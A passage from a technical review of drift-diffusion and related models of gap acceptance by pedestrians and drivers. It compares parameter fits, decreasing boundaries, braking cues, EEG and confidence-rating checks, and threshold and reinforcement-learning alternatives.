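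Dividing the crossing model's drift and boundary by its noise of 0.64 puts them on the same scale as the left-turn and overtaking models, which set the noise to 1. The crossing values in the next table apply to a car at constant speed near the threshold, where the drift responds most strongly to the gap.

| With the noise set to 1 | Crossing | Left turn | Overtaking (2024) | Overtaking (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
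| Drift added by 1 s more time-to-arrival | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Drift added by 10 m more distance | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Boundary | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | About 1.2, decreasing |

The boundaries are almost equal, but evidence fades in the crossing model, which makes its boundary harder to reach. The responses to time and distance differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Does the boundary fall as the gap closes?

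Bontje and colleagues count ten publications that use a decreasing boundary, but only five of them also tried a fixed one. The first left-turn experiment and a crossing study by Ma and colleagues favour the decreasing boundary, while the nudge experiment and the 2024 overtaking experiment favour the fixed one. In the fifth, the video study by Theisen and colleagues, the result depends on the statistical criterion.

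The 2023 overtaking model adds little support for a decreasing boundary, because Mohammad and colleagues did not test a fixed boundary in that study. The boundary in their preferred model falls only slightly, from 1.22 at a combined gap of 34 to 1.04 at a combined gap of 21.

The two left-turn experiments are harder to reconcile because they used the same manoeuvre and similar simulators. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues offer two explanations, one about the task and one about the method. The cars in the first experiment started further away, at 90 to 150 m instead of 80 m, which may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt. The second experiment also timed decisions to wait, which gave the fit more information about the boundaries.

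The starting point is another possible explanation. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula needed a decreasing boundary because drivers took longer to decide to go when the time-to-arrival was longer. A fixed boundary can produce the same pattern if the gaps are below the critical value. This result is derived from the model's equations, not from an experiment.

Take any path that the total can follow from its starting point x₀ to the go boundary B, arriving at time t. Compared with noise alone, a constant drift v multiplies the probability of that path by

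e^(v(B − x₀)) × e^(−v²t/2)

The first factor depends on the sign of the drift. It is the same for every path that ends at the go boundary, so it changes how many drivers go but not when they go. The second factor makes slow paths rarer and depends only on v². Drifts of −0.5 and +0.5 therefore give the same distribution of decision times among drivers who go.

The next table applies this to the left-turn model, with the car 80 m away and the drift held at its first value.

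| Time-to-arrival | Drift | Share going | Mean decision time when going | Mean decision time when waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 s | −1.0 | 42% | 0.40 s | 1.57 s |
| 5.5 s | −0.5 | 62% | 0.57 s | 1.97 s |
| 6.4 s | 0 | 84% | 0.68 s | 2.19 s |
| 7.3 s | +0.5 | 96% | 0.57 s | 1.97 s |
| 8.2 s | +1.0 | 99% | 0.40 s | 1.57 s |

Up to 6.4 seconds, a longer time-to-arrival weakens the evidence for waiting, and decisions to go become slower. Above 6.4 seconds, it strengthens the evidence for going, and decisions to go become faster. This reasoning assumes a constant drift, but the drift actually changes, falling by about 0.6 per second for a car at constant speed. The same reasoning shows that decisions to go still become slower as the gap grows, provided the drift is negative from the start.

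Slower decisions to go are therefore not enough to show that the boundary decreases. In the first experiment, drivers went in 47% of cases. If the total starts at zero, as in the model fitted to those data, this means roughly half of the gaps were above the critical value. If the total starts closer to the boundary for going, most or all of the gaps could have been below that value, and a fixed boundary could have produced the slowing. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula did not report a version with such a bias, but their data are public, so others could test this.

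One result of the first experiment counts against this explanation, because with a fixed boundary a greater distance should also have slowed decisions to go, and there was no evidence that it did. However, Bontje and Zgonnikov did find slower responses at greater distances in a later left-turn experiment. They kept the decreasing boundary but made it fall with the combined gap instead of time-to-arrival alone. In the nudge experiment, the decreasing boundary did not improve the fit even in models without a bias, and decisions to go did not clearly slow down with time-to-arrival at constant speed. A missing bias could explain why the first experiment seemed to need a decreasing boundary, but not why the two experiments found different response times.

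Urgency may also work differently for going and waiting. Bontje and Zgonnikov tested a model with a separate evidence total for each response, where the first total to reach its boundary determines the response. They let the two boundaries differ in height and in how fast they fall, because going carries more risk. This comes close to what Theisen and colleagues wanted to test but could not fit. Even if a decreasing boundary fits better, it may not be the right mechanism. Bontje and colleagues point out that urgency could instead make people respond more strongly to the same evidence, which would affect their choices and timing in similar ways.

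### When braking counts as evidence

When the approaching vehicle brakes, its time-to-arrival is longer than it would otherwise have been, and all three models respond to that. Only the crossing model adds a separate term for the change in time-to-arrival. In the left-turn model, a separate term for acceleration received a very small weight and did not improve the fit.

These terms measure different things. The left-turn study used acceleration, which stays at −4 m/s² while the vehicle brakes. The crossing model uses one plus the rate of change of time-to-arrival, a cue that grows as the car slows down. During the long slowing in the nudge experiment, this cue rises from 1.4 when braking begins to 5.2 two seconds later for the vehicle that starts 5.5 seconds away. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues therefore did not test whether drivers use the crossing model's cue.

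Pedestrians also had more opportunity than left-turning drivers to respond to braking. Most left-turning drivers who went decided within about a second, and the vehicle did not begin to brake until a quarter of a second had passed. Pedestrians who did not cross early could watch a car slow down for several seconds. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues add that 80 m is further than in most crossing studies and that their simulator had limited visual detail, both of which make braking harder to see. They also suggest that the effect of braking may not be proportional to its length or strength. Brief braking might matter only through the time it adds, while long or hard braking might be an obvious sign that the vehicle is giving way.

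The crossing model also needs its slowing term partly to make up for its distance term, which leaves the actual time-to-arrival a quarter of the weight. If braking adds 2 seconds to the time-to-arrival, the model's estimate rises by about half a second before the slowing term is added. In the left-turn model, almost the full 2 seconds count. The fits by Pekkanen and colleagues are consistent with this. Without the distance term, the weight on slowing falls from 0.59 to 0.38, and without the slowing term, the weight on distance falls from 0.75 to 0.32. But the slowing term also modestly improved the fit of a model without distance, so it probably does more than correct for the distance term.

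The overtaking model also gives distance a large weight, but it has no slowing term. The next table shows how much one second of braking raises the drift compared with keeping a constant speed. The left-turn rows use the slowing nudge of 4 m/s², and the overtaking rows use the strong nudge of 5 m/s², with the driver travelling at 45 km/h.

| Starting gap | Time-to-arrival added | Distance added | Rise in drift |
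|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, 80 m, 4.5 s | 1.1 s | 2 m | 0.6 |
| Left turn, 80 m, 5.5 s | 1.8 s | 2 m | 1.0 |
| Overtaking, 240 m, 6 s | 0.8 s | 2.5 m | 0.10 |
| Overtaking, 280 m, 6 s | 0.7 s | 2.5 m | 0.10 |
| Overtaking, 240 m, 10 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 m | 0.19 |
| Overtaking, 280 m, 10 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 m | 0.17 |

Although the braking is stronger in overtaking, it raises the drift by only 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in the left turn. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, so a rise of 0.1 barely changes the predictions.

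Yet the same model's predictions differ between starting gaps of 6 and 10 seconds, mostly because the distance shrinks at different rates. When the oncoming vehicle appears 280 m away, the extra 4 seconds add only 0.2 to the drift. One second later, the vehicle with the 10-second gap is 19 m further away than the one with the 6-second gap, and the difference in drift has grown to 0.7. A brief nudge cannot have a comparable effect because it adds only 2.5 m to the distance in its first second.

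Mohammad and colleagues point to the long distances, as well as eyesight and the screen, as reasons why their nudges had no detectable effect. Drivers in a study of narrow passages did adapt to an oncoming vehicle's changing speed, but that vehicle was only about 50 m away.

A rough calculation suggests that the display could not have shown the early part of the braking. If the 65-inch screen had full-HD resolution and showed the scene at its true angular size to a driver 1.5 m away, a car 1.8 m wide and 250 m ahead would be about 14 pixels wide. After one second of the strong nudge, its image would be about 1% (a seventh of a pixel) narrower than that of a car at constant speed. After two seconds, the difference would still be less than one pixel.

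The start of the nudge might not be much easier to notice on a real road. The eye can normally separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. The car in this example would be about 25 arcminutes wide, and its width would change by a quarter of an arcminute after one second of braking and by a little more than one after two seconds. Drivers also have no car at constant speed next to it for comparison. Distance therefore seems the most likely reason the start of the nudge was hard to notice, and a sharper screen alone would probably not have been enough. A longer or closer nudge might still work, but the overtaking parameters could not predict how well, because they come from drivers who may never have seen the vehicle slow down.

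### Why the weights on distance cannot be compared directly

The weight on distance, b, is 0.005 seconds per metre in the left-turn model, 0.52 in the 2024 overtaking model and 0.11 in the 2023 one. Taken at face value, the 2024 estimate means that overtaking drivers gave distance, relative to time, about a hundred times as much weight as drivers turning left did.

The left-turn value is unreliable because every vehicle in the nudge experiment started 80 m away. If b were 0.05 instead of 0.005, the distance would add 4 seconds to the combined gap instead of 0.4. Raising the critical gap from 6.8 to 10.4 would offset this increase and leave the starting drift unchanged in every trial. The two sets of values would then differ only in how the drift changes as the vehicle approaches, and at constant speed, the slower and faster vehicles are just 3 m apart after one second.

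The first left-turn experiment varied distance and time separately, so it gives a better idea of how much distance matters. In the regression of Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, the coefficient was 1.4 for a 30 m step in distance and 1.0 for a one-second step in time, so an extra metre affected drivers' decisions about as much as an extra 0.05 seconds. The same calculation for the 2024 overtaking experiment gives 0.17 seconds per metre. Using these estimates reduces the difference between the manoeuvres from a factor of 100 to about 3.5.

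These ratios describe how the starting gap affects the final choice, so they are not estimates of b, which describes the evidence at each moment. In the overtaking model, for example, part of the effect of time-to-arrival comes from how fast the distance shrinks, so b must be larger to match the same choices. But the ratios use the same method for both manoeuvres, and a factor of 3.5 is plausible. If drivers can judge distance better than speed, as the TU Delft text argues, they should rely more on distance when the vehicle is too far away for them to judge its speed well.

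The critical gaps are not comparable either, because each includes the weighted distance. With the 2024 overtaking value of 148 and the oncoming vehicle 240 m away, the evidence favours overtaking only if the time-to-arrival is more than 23 seconds. At 280 m, 2.4 seconds are enough. Beyond 285 m, the starting evidence favours overtaking however fast the vehicle is approaching, which is implausible. With the 2023 values, the critical time-to-arrival falls much less, from 21 seconds at 240 m to 16 seconds at 280 m. The 2024 model may describe the four gaps it was fitted to, but it is unsafe to use at distances even slightly outside them.

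### What the starting point stands for

In the left-turn and overtaking models, the total starts biased toward going. Drivers who waited for the car to pass before turning left were also following the instructions, so the instructions may not explain the left-turn bias, as Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues suggest they do. In laboratory experiments, the frequency of the two answers can explain such a bias, but it can't here because drivers went in only about half of the trials. Impatience is still a possible explanation, since many drivers were already pressing the accelerator before they could see the oncoming car.

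Momentum is a more natural explanation for the bias in overtaking, where the driver is already moving, but it cannot explain the bias in general, because the left-turning drivers were stationary and had a much stronger bias than the overtaking drivers. If the 2024 overtaking formula applied to a stationary driver, the total would start 44% of the way towards waiting, whereas in the left-turn model it starts 67% of the way towards going.

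A bias can also make up for something the model leaves out. In both experiments, decisions to go were on average about a second faster than decisions to wait. If the total started at zero and the drift stayed constant, the two would take equally long at any given gap, because the paths to the two boundaries would mirror each other. The falling drift creates part of the difference, since late decisions are more likely to be decisions to wait. The starting point has to account for most of the rest, because each model uses the same non-decision time for both responses.

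Some of what remains may come from the measurements, since each experiment used different markers for the two decisions. Bontje and Zgonnikov used a button for both, found no clear difference in timing, and fitted their models without a bias. The left-turn bias therefore seems to be at least partly a product of the method. The evidence for a real effect is stronger in overtaking, where the starting point explains both the overall gap between the two decisions and a difference between slow and fast drivers, although speed may partly reflect eagerness.

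The question cannot be answered for pedestrians with this model, because its single boundary cannot separate eagerness to cross from a low need for evidence.

### How the parameters trade off

The fits do not cleanly separate the mental quantities that the parameters are named after, such as caution, bias and memory. The leak in the crossing model shows how much an estimate can depend on what else the model includes. In the full model, half of the accumulated evidence is lost after 0.38 seconds. Without the slowing term, the same data give 0.16 seconds, although the pedestrians' memory for evidence did not change. With no braking cue in the model, the late crossings are fitted by a faster loss of earlier evidence, and the noise and boundary also fall by about half.

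Non-decision time also differs between the models. It averages 1.0 second in the 2023 overtaking model and 0.53 seconds in the 2024 one, although seeing a vehicle and moving the controls should take about the same time in both. The studies used different markers for the decision to overtake, which can change the estimate even if people see and respond just as quickly. In the left-turn models, adding a bias raised the average non-decision time from almost zero to 0.19 seconds, because less evidence then had to accumulate before a fast decision to go.

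The nudge experiment used a single starting distance, which left the weight on distance and the critical gap largely interchangeable. Separating them requires several starting distances, not just more trials. Separating caution from non-decision time requires the same marker for both responses and enough trials from each person, and Bontje and colleagues recommend models that estimate individual and group values together. They also recommend adding new components one at a time and testing each on data not used in the fit.

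The trade-offs matter less for prediction than for interpretation, as long as each model's parameters are used as a set and the situation is close to the original experiment. They become a problem when a developer combines values from different studies. For example, putting the overtaking model's distance weight of 0.52 into the left-turn model would add more than 41 seconds to the combined gap for a car 80 m away. With the critical gap still at 6.8, almost every simulated driver would turn in front of that car.

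## Brain recordings and confidence ratings as checks on the models

Experiments on gap acceptance record what people do and when. They don't directly measure the accumulated evidence in the models, and different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour.

Dividing both the evidence total and the boundary by the boundary's height at each moment turns a model with a decreasing boundary into one with a boundary fixed at 1. The rescaled total still reaches the boundary at the same instant in every trial. The rescaled model describes a person who always needs the same amount of evidence but gives the accumulated evidence more and more weight as the gap closes. Both models predict identical choices and response times, so they cannot be distinguished from such data, however much is collected. A process without accumulation could also fit the data if it triggered responses at the right times,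 although it might need separate settings for every gap.

In the original version, the person responds at a lower total when the car is closer, whereas in the rescaled version they always respond at the same total. A measure that tracked the total could therefore distinguish the two, provided the modellers had not used it to fit them. Bontje and colleagues found comparisons with such a measure in only three of the 28 publications they reviewed. Two recorded brain activity during crossing decisions, one asked left-turning drivers how confident they were, and none concerned overtaking.

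### A brain signal that builds up before a response

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving models of pedestrian crossing behavior using neural signatures of decision-making*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) in 16 people aged 26 to 42. In each of 256 trials, an on-screen car appeared 40 m away and approached at a constant speed, arriving after 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4 seconds. Participants pressed a key to cross, either before or after the car passed, and the simulation then moved them across a 4.2 m road at 1.6 m/s. If the car hit them, they heard a beep.

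The relevant brain signal is the centro-parietal positivity, a voltage that electrodes pick up over the top and back of the head. In laboratory tasks such as judging moving dots, it climbs as people gather evidence and peaks when they respond. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in the crossing task, where the voltage began to climb about 0.35 seconds after the car appeared and peaked around the key press.

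They compared this signal with drift-diffusion models that they had fitted to each person's choices and response times alone. Three of the four models adapt the left-turn model, with a drift based on time-to-arrival. The fourth has a value-based drift, which depends on how much the pedestrian expects to gain by crossing now instead of after the car. For a car at constant speed, its formula amounts to

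s(t) = ∫₀^TTA(t) tanh(U − c/τ) dτ

Here U is the benefit of each second of progress, and c/τ is the discomfort of crossing when the car is τ seconds away. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the net value of each second between −1 and 1. Adding up these values until the car arrives gives the advantage of not waiting.

In this form, the value-based drift also depends only on time-to-arrival, but it follows a curve instead of a straight line. The table compares a curve, with U and c both set to 1 for illustration, to a straight line with a slope of 0.6 and a critical gap of 2.7 seconds.

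| Time-to-arrival | Value-based drift | Straight-line drift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 3 s | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| 1 s | −0.65 | −1.02 |
| 0 s | 0 | −1.62 |

The two are almost the same above 2 seconds, and anyone who wanted to cross safely ahead of the car had to set off before then. This may be why the participants' behaviour hardly separated the models. With a decreasing boundary, the AIC was 22,445 for the value-based drift and 22,456 for the drift based on time-to-arrival, over about 4,100 trials. With the time-to-arrival drift, fixing the boundary raised the AIC to 22,628, and holding the drift constant as well raised it to 22,647. None of the four models had a starting-point bias, so the case for a decreasing boundary has the same weakness here as in the first left-turn experiment.

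The brain signal gave clearer support for the value-based drift. Over the last 0.4 seconds before people crossed ahead of the car, the average voltage correlated with the accumulated evidence in both models (p < 0.01), but more strongly in the value-based model at all four gaps. In that model, unlike the other, a given amount of evidence also corresponded to about the same voltage at every gap.

The second finding is more convincing than the first, because any two quantities that climb steadily for 0.4 seconds will correlate strongly, and the hundred or so voltage readings in that time are not independent. Ma and colleagues accept that people might use a visual rule of thumb that happens to approximate expected value. Their result therefore supports a particular curve relating time-to-arrival to evidence, but only indirectly supports the idea that pedestrians weigh costs and benefits.

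The voltage at the key press was higher for the 3.5- and 4-second gaps than for the two shorter ones. A decreasing boundary predicts this difference, and the result counts against the rescaled version, in which the total at the response never varies. However, Ma and colleagues suggest that the difference may instead arise because evidence keeps accumulating between the decision and the key press, and more of it would build up where the evidence is strong.

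### Crossing while counting letters

In *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave almost the same task to 25 people. In half the blocks, participants also counted how often a particular letter occurred in an audio recording. While counting, they crossed ahead of the car more often at the two shorter gaps and less often at the two longer ones (p = 0.004). They also took longer to decide to cross ahead of the car (p < 0.001), and the car hit them more often.

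Mental load could weaken people's response to the evidence, make them less inclined to cross however long the gap is, or make the evidence noisier. The next table shows the effect of each in a simple model with no bias, fixed boundaries at ±1.3 and a constant drift of 1 for a long gap and −1 for a short one.

| Effect of load | Going, long gap | Going, short gap | Mean decision time, long gap | Mean decision time, short gap |
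|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 7% | 1.12 s | 1.12 s |
| Drift halved | 79% | 21% | 1.49 s | 1.49 s |
| Drift lowered by 0.5 | 79% | 2% | 1.49 s | 0.83 s |
| Variance of the noise doubled | 79% | 21% | 0.74 s | 0.74 s |

Halving the drift and doubling the noise variance have the same effect on choices, but halving the drift slows decisions while doubling the variance speeds them up. Participants decided more slowly while counting, so only a weaker response to evidence (a lower drift) matches both their choices and their decision times. Ma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their fuller models, which have decreasing boundaries. The weaker response fitted best with either kind of drift, and the value-based version had the lowest AIC of the six models.

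All six models failed at the most dangerous gap, when the car was 2.5 seconds away and participants were not counting. Participants crossed ahead of the car less often and responded faster than any model predicted, so the best model predicted too many collisions. Ma and colleagues calculated that crossing took 2.22 seconds, which left only 0.28 seconds to respond, barely enough time to see a car and press a key.

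The brain signal was weaker during counting at all four gaps. The value-based model with a weaker response to evidence reproduced this, including the lower peak at the key press, while the value-based models with a separate push or extra noise did not. Its accumulated evidence also correlated most strongly with the voltage, both with and without counting.

This agreement is encouraging, but part of the weakening in the signal may reflect divided attention in general, since another brain response, the P300, also shrinks when people do a demanding second task. Ma and colleagues compared the signal only with the value-based models, so the neural evidence for preferring a value-based drift to one based on time-to-arrival still comes from the 16 people in the first experiment.

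### How confidence separated two models

*How Sure is the Driver?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024; the published version of *Are you sure?*) had 17 drivers each make 80 left turns in a simulator. A truck hid the oncoming car until it was 70 or 90 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. After each turn, drivers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they had been when they pressed the button to go or wait.

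Larger gaps made drivers more confident about going and less confident about waiting. An extra second of time-to-arrival raised their confidence rating by 0.74 points after a decision to go and lowered it by 0.38 after a decision to wait. Drivers were also less confident when they took longer to decide.

Bontje and Zgonnikov compared a single-total model with a race between separate totals for going and waiting. Both models fitted the choices and response times about equally well. The error was 1.53 for the single-total model, which has seven parameters, and 1.45 for the race model, which has ten.

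They then assumed that confidence rises linearly with the evidence for the chosen response. In the single-total model, this evidence is how far the total lies towards the chosen side. In the race model, confidence is higher when the losing total is lower. They calculated confidence from the evidence either at the moment of the decision or after one more second of accumulation. The next table gives the error in the predicted ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

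| Model | At the decision | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Single total | 0.403 | 0.107 |
| Race between two totals | 0.258 | 0.274 |

In a model with a single running total of evidence, the total is always at the boundary when the driver decides, so only the boundary's height can affect confidence. In this model the boundary is higher for larger gaps, which would make drivers more confident about both going and waiting. Letting evidence accumulate after the decision corrects this prediction. The next table uses the fitted parameters, with the boundary and the drift held at their starting values.

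| | 70 m, 5.5 s | 90 m, 6.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Evidence for the chosen response at the decision | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One second after deciding to go | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| One second after deciding to wait | 1.6 | −1.6 |

A larger gap now leaves more evidence for the choice after a decision to go and less after a decision to wait, as in the confidence ratings. The race model produces this pattern without the extra second of accumulation, because a larger gap lowers the total evidence for waiting and raises the total for going. However, the race model matched the size of the ratings less well, and adding further accumulation did not improve the match.

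The ratings are only partly independent of the fit. Bontje and Zgonnikov estimated the decision parameters without them, but used them to set the height and slope of the lines that turn evidence into confidence, with separate lines for going and waiting. The model therefore has four adjustable values to match only eight average ratings, one for each combination of four gaps and two responses.

Drivers also gave their ratings after the turn, on average about 3 seconds after first seeing the car if they went and 6 seconds if they waited. By then they had seen how the decision turned out, so hindsight could have changed their ratings even if the original accumulation had stopped. Varying the length of the extra accumulation made little difference, so the ratings cannot be used to estimate how long it might last. It is also unclear when the decision ended, because the fitted average non-decision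 time is 1.51 seconds, which is implausibly long for seeing a car and pressing a button.

Changes of mind are a more direct sign that drivers keep judging the gap. In 3.4% of decisions, drivers did the opposite of what they had indicated, usually by pressing "go" and then waiting. Continued accumulation could explain these reversals, but Bontje and Zgonnikov excluded them from the analysis.

### Does the brain signal produce the decision?

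The centro-parietal signal also peaked when people crossed after the car had passed, though at a lower voltage. Ma and colleagues point out that crossing after the car is more of a timing task, in which the person waits for the car to pass and then presses the key. A peak at the key press therefore need not come from judging a gap. The signal could partly reflect preparation for the movement, or follow a decision produced by other brain activity. To show that it drives the decision, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether people's choices or response times changed, which neither brain study did.

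All three studies also compared accumulation models only with one another, so their results can support a particular drift or number of totals but cannot show that accumulation predicts behaviour better than a rule based on the gap at each moment. Bontje and colleagues note that the conclusions about mental load and about confidence each rest on a single publication.

For overtaking, such a check could test the speed-dependent starting point. If faster drivers are inclined to overtake before they can see the gap, a suitable measure should show that inclination while the lead vehicle still blocks their view. Confidence ratings would be easier to collect than brain recordings, because eye and body movements disturb EEG and an overtaking driver has to look around and steer. But drivers would have to give the ratings before the oncoming vehicle appeared, since later ratings would mix their initial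 inclination with their judgement of the gap.

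## Prediction tests against other kinds of models

An evidence accumulation model can describe how people decide and still predict their behaviour no better than a model without accumulation. The model that best predicts whether a person will go may also be worse than others at predicting when they will start or what path they will take.

### A threshold for noticing that a car is slowing

In *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025) replace the running total of evidence with two simpler steps. When a gap opens, pedestrians make one quick decision about whether to take it. Those who reject it do not reconsider until they notice the car slowing.

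The quick decision depends on how fast the car's image grows on the eye. A car of width w, at distance d and speed v, takes up a visual angle that grows at

expansion rate = wv / (d² + w²/4)

At a constant speed v, the car's distance is v times its time-to-arrival, T, so the expansion rate is roughly w/(vT²). If two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is further away and its image grows more slowly. The chance of crossing follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the expansion rate. With the fitted coefficients, the odds of crossing are proportional to about T^4.5 × v^2.25. When the car is 5 seconds away, 70% of pedestrians accept the gap at 25 mph and 83% at 35 mph. At 4 seconds, 46% and 64% accept it. Pekkanen and colleagues needed a separate distance term to reproduce people's tendency to cross more often in front of faster cars, whereas here the expansion rate alone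 produces the effect.

Pedestrians who reject the gap notice the car slowing when the rate of change of its time-to-arrival passes a threshold. In theory the threshold should be −0.5, the value for a car braking just hard enough to stop in time. From then on, they may cross at each small rise in the rate, with a probability that grows from under 1% to about 20%. Anyone still waiting crosses once the car has stopped.

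The delay between a decision and the first step follows a skewed distribution, the shifted Wald. A drift-diffusion model with one boundary and a constant drift produces exactly this distribution, so the timing part of the model partly resembles evidence accumulation. However, nothing the car does during the delay can change the decision.

Every step is a simple formula, so the approach runs quickly and is easy to extend. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, had already applied the quick decision to a stream of cars. In that version, pedestrians are less likely to accept a gap if it looks at least as dangerous as one they have already rejected, or if the next gap looks safer. Adding these comparisons significantly improved the predictions. The accumulation models for crossing deal with only one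 gap at a time.

### The threshold model against an accumulation model

Tian and colleagues tested the 2025 model on the Leeds walking experiment, using the trials in which the second car gave way without an external display. The trials came from 60 participants and covered 12 combinations of speed and gap. They compared the model with the crossing model of Pekkanen and colleagues and with a small neural network. Ten times a second, the network uses the car's speed, acceleration and distance to estimate the chance that a pedestrian crosses at that moment.

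The measure for each condition is the largest vertical distance between the predicted and observed cumulative curves of crossing times. It ranges from 0, when the curves are identical, to 1, when the predicted and observed times do not overlap. The table shows the average over the three speeds.

| | Threshold model | Accumulation model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s gap | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
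| 3 s gap | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 s gap | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5 s gap | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Conditions matched, out of 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Typical error in mean crossing time | 0.29 or 0.35 s | 0.49 s | 0.69 s |

A condition counts as matched if the predicted and observed times did not differ significantly in a statistical test. One of the threshold model's ten matches is borderline, because its test value was 0.16, above the usual cut-off of about 0.14 for samples of this size. Tian and colleagues give two different figures for the model's error in mean crossing time, but both are lower than the other models' errors.

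At the shortest gap, the threshold and accumulation models did equally well. The accumulation model did worse at the longer gaps, where it predicted too many crossings in front of a car that was still moving fairly fast. For example, when the second car was 4 seconds behind the first at 25 mph, the model predicted that quite a few people would set off 1 to 3 seconds after the first car passed, but almost nobody did.

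This error may arise because the model has only one boundary. In the model, pedestrians who have not crossed remain undecided, so noise keeps pushing some of them over the boundary for as long as the drift stays fairly high. The real pedestrians behaved as if they had decided against the gap and then changed their minds when the car slowed. A second boundary for waiting could reproduce the lull if the model also let people reconsider.

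However, the comparison was uneven, because Tian and colleagues fitted the threshold model to the same trials on which they tested it but did not refit the accumulation model. After rounding, the values they list for the accumulation model match those that Pekkanen and colleagues had estimated from 20 other people pressing a button in a headset. These include the value for the moment at which a car counts as having passed, although Pekkanen and colleagues had found that a different value fitted the walking experiment far better. Correcting that value alone would not remove the surplus crossings, because it would make simulated pedestrians set off earlier, but refitting the leak, noise and boundary might. The result shows that the threshold model can describe these crossings well and that the accumulation model's parameters transferred poorly from pressing a button to walking, but not which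 model would better predict the decisions of new pedestrians.

The evidence for the threshold itself is also weaker than it looks. Tian and colleagues found the best fit at −0.44 and take this as support for the theoretical −0.5. But every car braked steadily from 38.5 m away and stopped 2.5 m away, and for such a car the rate of change of time-to-arrival depends only on its distance:

rate = d / (2(d − 2.5)) − 1

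The rate is already −0.47 when the car starts to brake, so with a threshold of −0.5 pedestrians would notice the braking immediately. The rate does not reach −0.44 until the car is 23 m away, 1.1 to 1.5 seconds later. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people reconsider because they see the car slowing or because it has come within 23 m. Testing with cars that stop at different distances would separate the two explanations.

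The neural network was not a strong benchmark either. Tian and colleagues built it themselves because they knew of no existing network that predicted when people cross in front of yielding cars. It has 3,169 adjustable weights, and its inputs describe only the current moment. They accept that a larger network might predict better.

### Learning the best behaviour under noisy vision

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues take another approach in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. They specify only what a pedestrian can see and the pedestrian's goals, not how the pedestrian decides. A program then learns by trial and error which behaviour works best, a method known as reinforcement learning. The approach is based on computational rationality, the theory that people behave as well as the limits of their minds and bodies allow.

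A simulated pedestrian scores 20 points for crossing safely and loses 20 if the car hits them. They also lose c/T points for crossing in front of a car, where T is the car's estimated time-to-arrival and c sets how uncomfortable the pedestrian finds an approaching car. Taking longer carries a small penalty, but most of the incentive to hurry comes from a setting in the learning method that makes points worth 1% less for each tenth of a second of delay.

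Suppose c is 20 and the car is 5 seconds away. Crossing now is worth 20 − 4 = 16 points, while waiting for the car to pass is worth about 12, because the 20 points come 5 seconds later. If the car is 2.5 seconds away, crossing now is worth 12 points and waiting about 16. A pedestrian with perfect vision would therefore cross in the longer gap and wait in the shorter one.

Pedestrians' vision is imperfect, so the model has them judge a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, with random error. For eyes 1.6 m above the ground, an error of 0.1 degrees changes the apparent distance by about 0.4 m when the car is 20 m away and by about 4 m when it is 60 m away. The model then uses a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, to combine successive observations into the best available estimate of the car's position and speed.

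Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a neural network on up to 45,000 simulated crossings with many different levels of visual noise and discomfort. They then looked for the levels that best matched the 20 participants in the headset experiment of Giles and colleagues. The table compares versions of the model on the 14 approaches with usable data.

| Version | Fitted values | Log-likelihood | AIC | Average error in mean crossing time |
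|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no discomfort | 0 | −1,289 | 2,578 | 2.90 s |
| Discomfort only | 20 | −594 | 1,227 | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | 20 | −588 | 1,215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, separate values for each person | 40 | −533 | 1,146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, the same values for everyone | 2 | −547 | 1,098 | 0.36 s |

With perfect vision and no discomfort, simulated pedestrians crossed immediately whenever it was safe. The model needed both imperfect vision and discomfort to behave like people. Using the same vision and discomfort values for everyone gave the lowest AIC, so 14 crossings per person were too few to justify separate values for each person.

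The accumulation model of Pekkanen and colleagues was equally accurate over the same 14 approaches, with an average error of 0.36 seconds, but it has eight fitted values, compared with the learned model's two. This comparison somewhat overstates the learned model's simplicity, because Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues set the rewards by hand and fixed the average delay between deciding and pressing the button at 0.6 seconds. Both models also had the advantage of being scored on the data used to fit them.

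People cross earlier in front of yielding cars that start close by at a low speed, and the learned model reproduces this while the accumulation model does not. At the same time-to-arrival, a slower car is nearer, so the simulated pedestrian can see its position more accurately. The slower car also causes the pedestrian less discomfort as it slows down.

Earlier researchers described people's preference for gaps in front of faster cars as a bias, in which people rely too much on distance or on how fast the car's image grows. In the learned model, the same preference emerges as the best strategy for someone with noisy vision. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that estimates of time-to-arrival vary more for slower cars, which makes caution worthwhile, but they have not fully explained the effect. Although the model's assumptions are easy to state, they also cannot fully explain why a little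 visual noise makes it slower to cross than a lot of noise, while no noise makes it cross at once.

Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, extended the approach to real encounters at a crossing without signals. In their model, the pedestrian and the driver both learn, and both have limits on what they can see and how they can move. The model was more realistic than versions with only one kind of limit, and it outperformed a network trained to copy the recorded behaviour. The dataset was small, which puts copying at a disadvantage, so a network trained on far more recordings might outperform the model.

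### When each road user considers what the other will do

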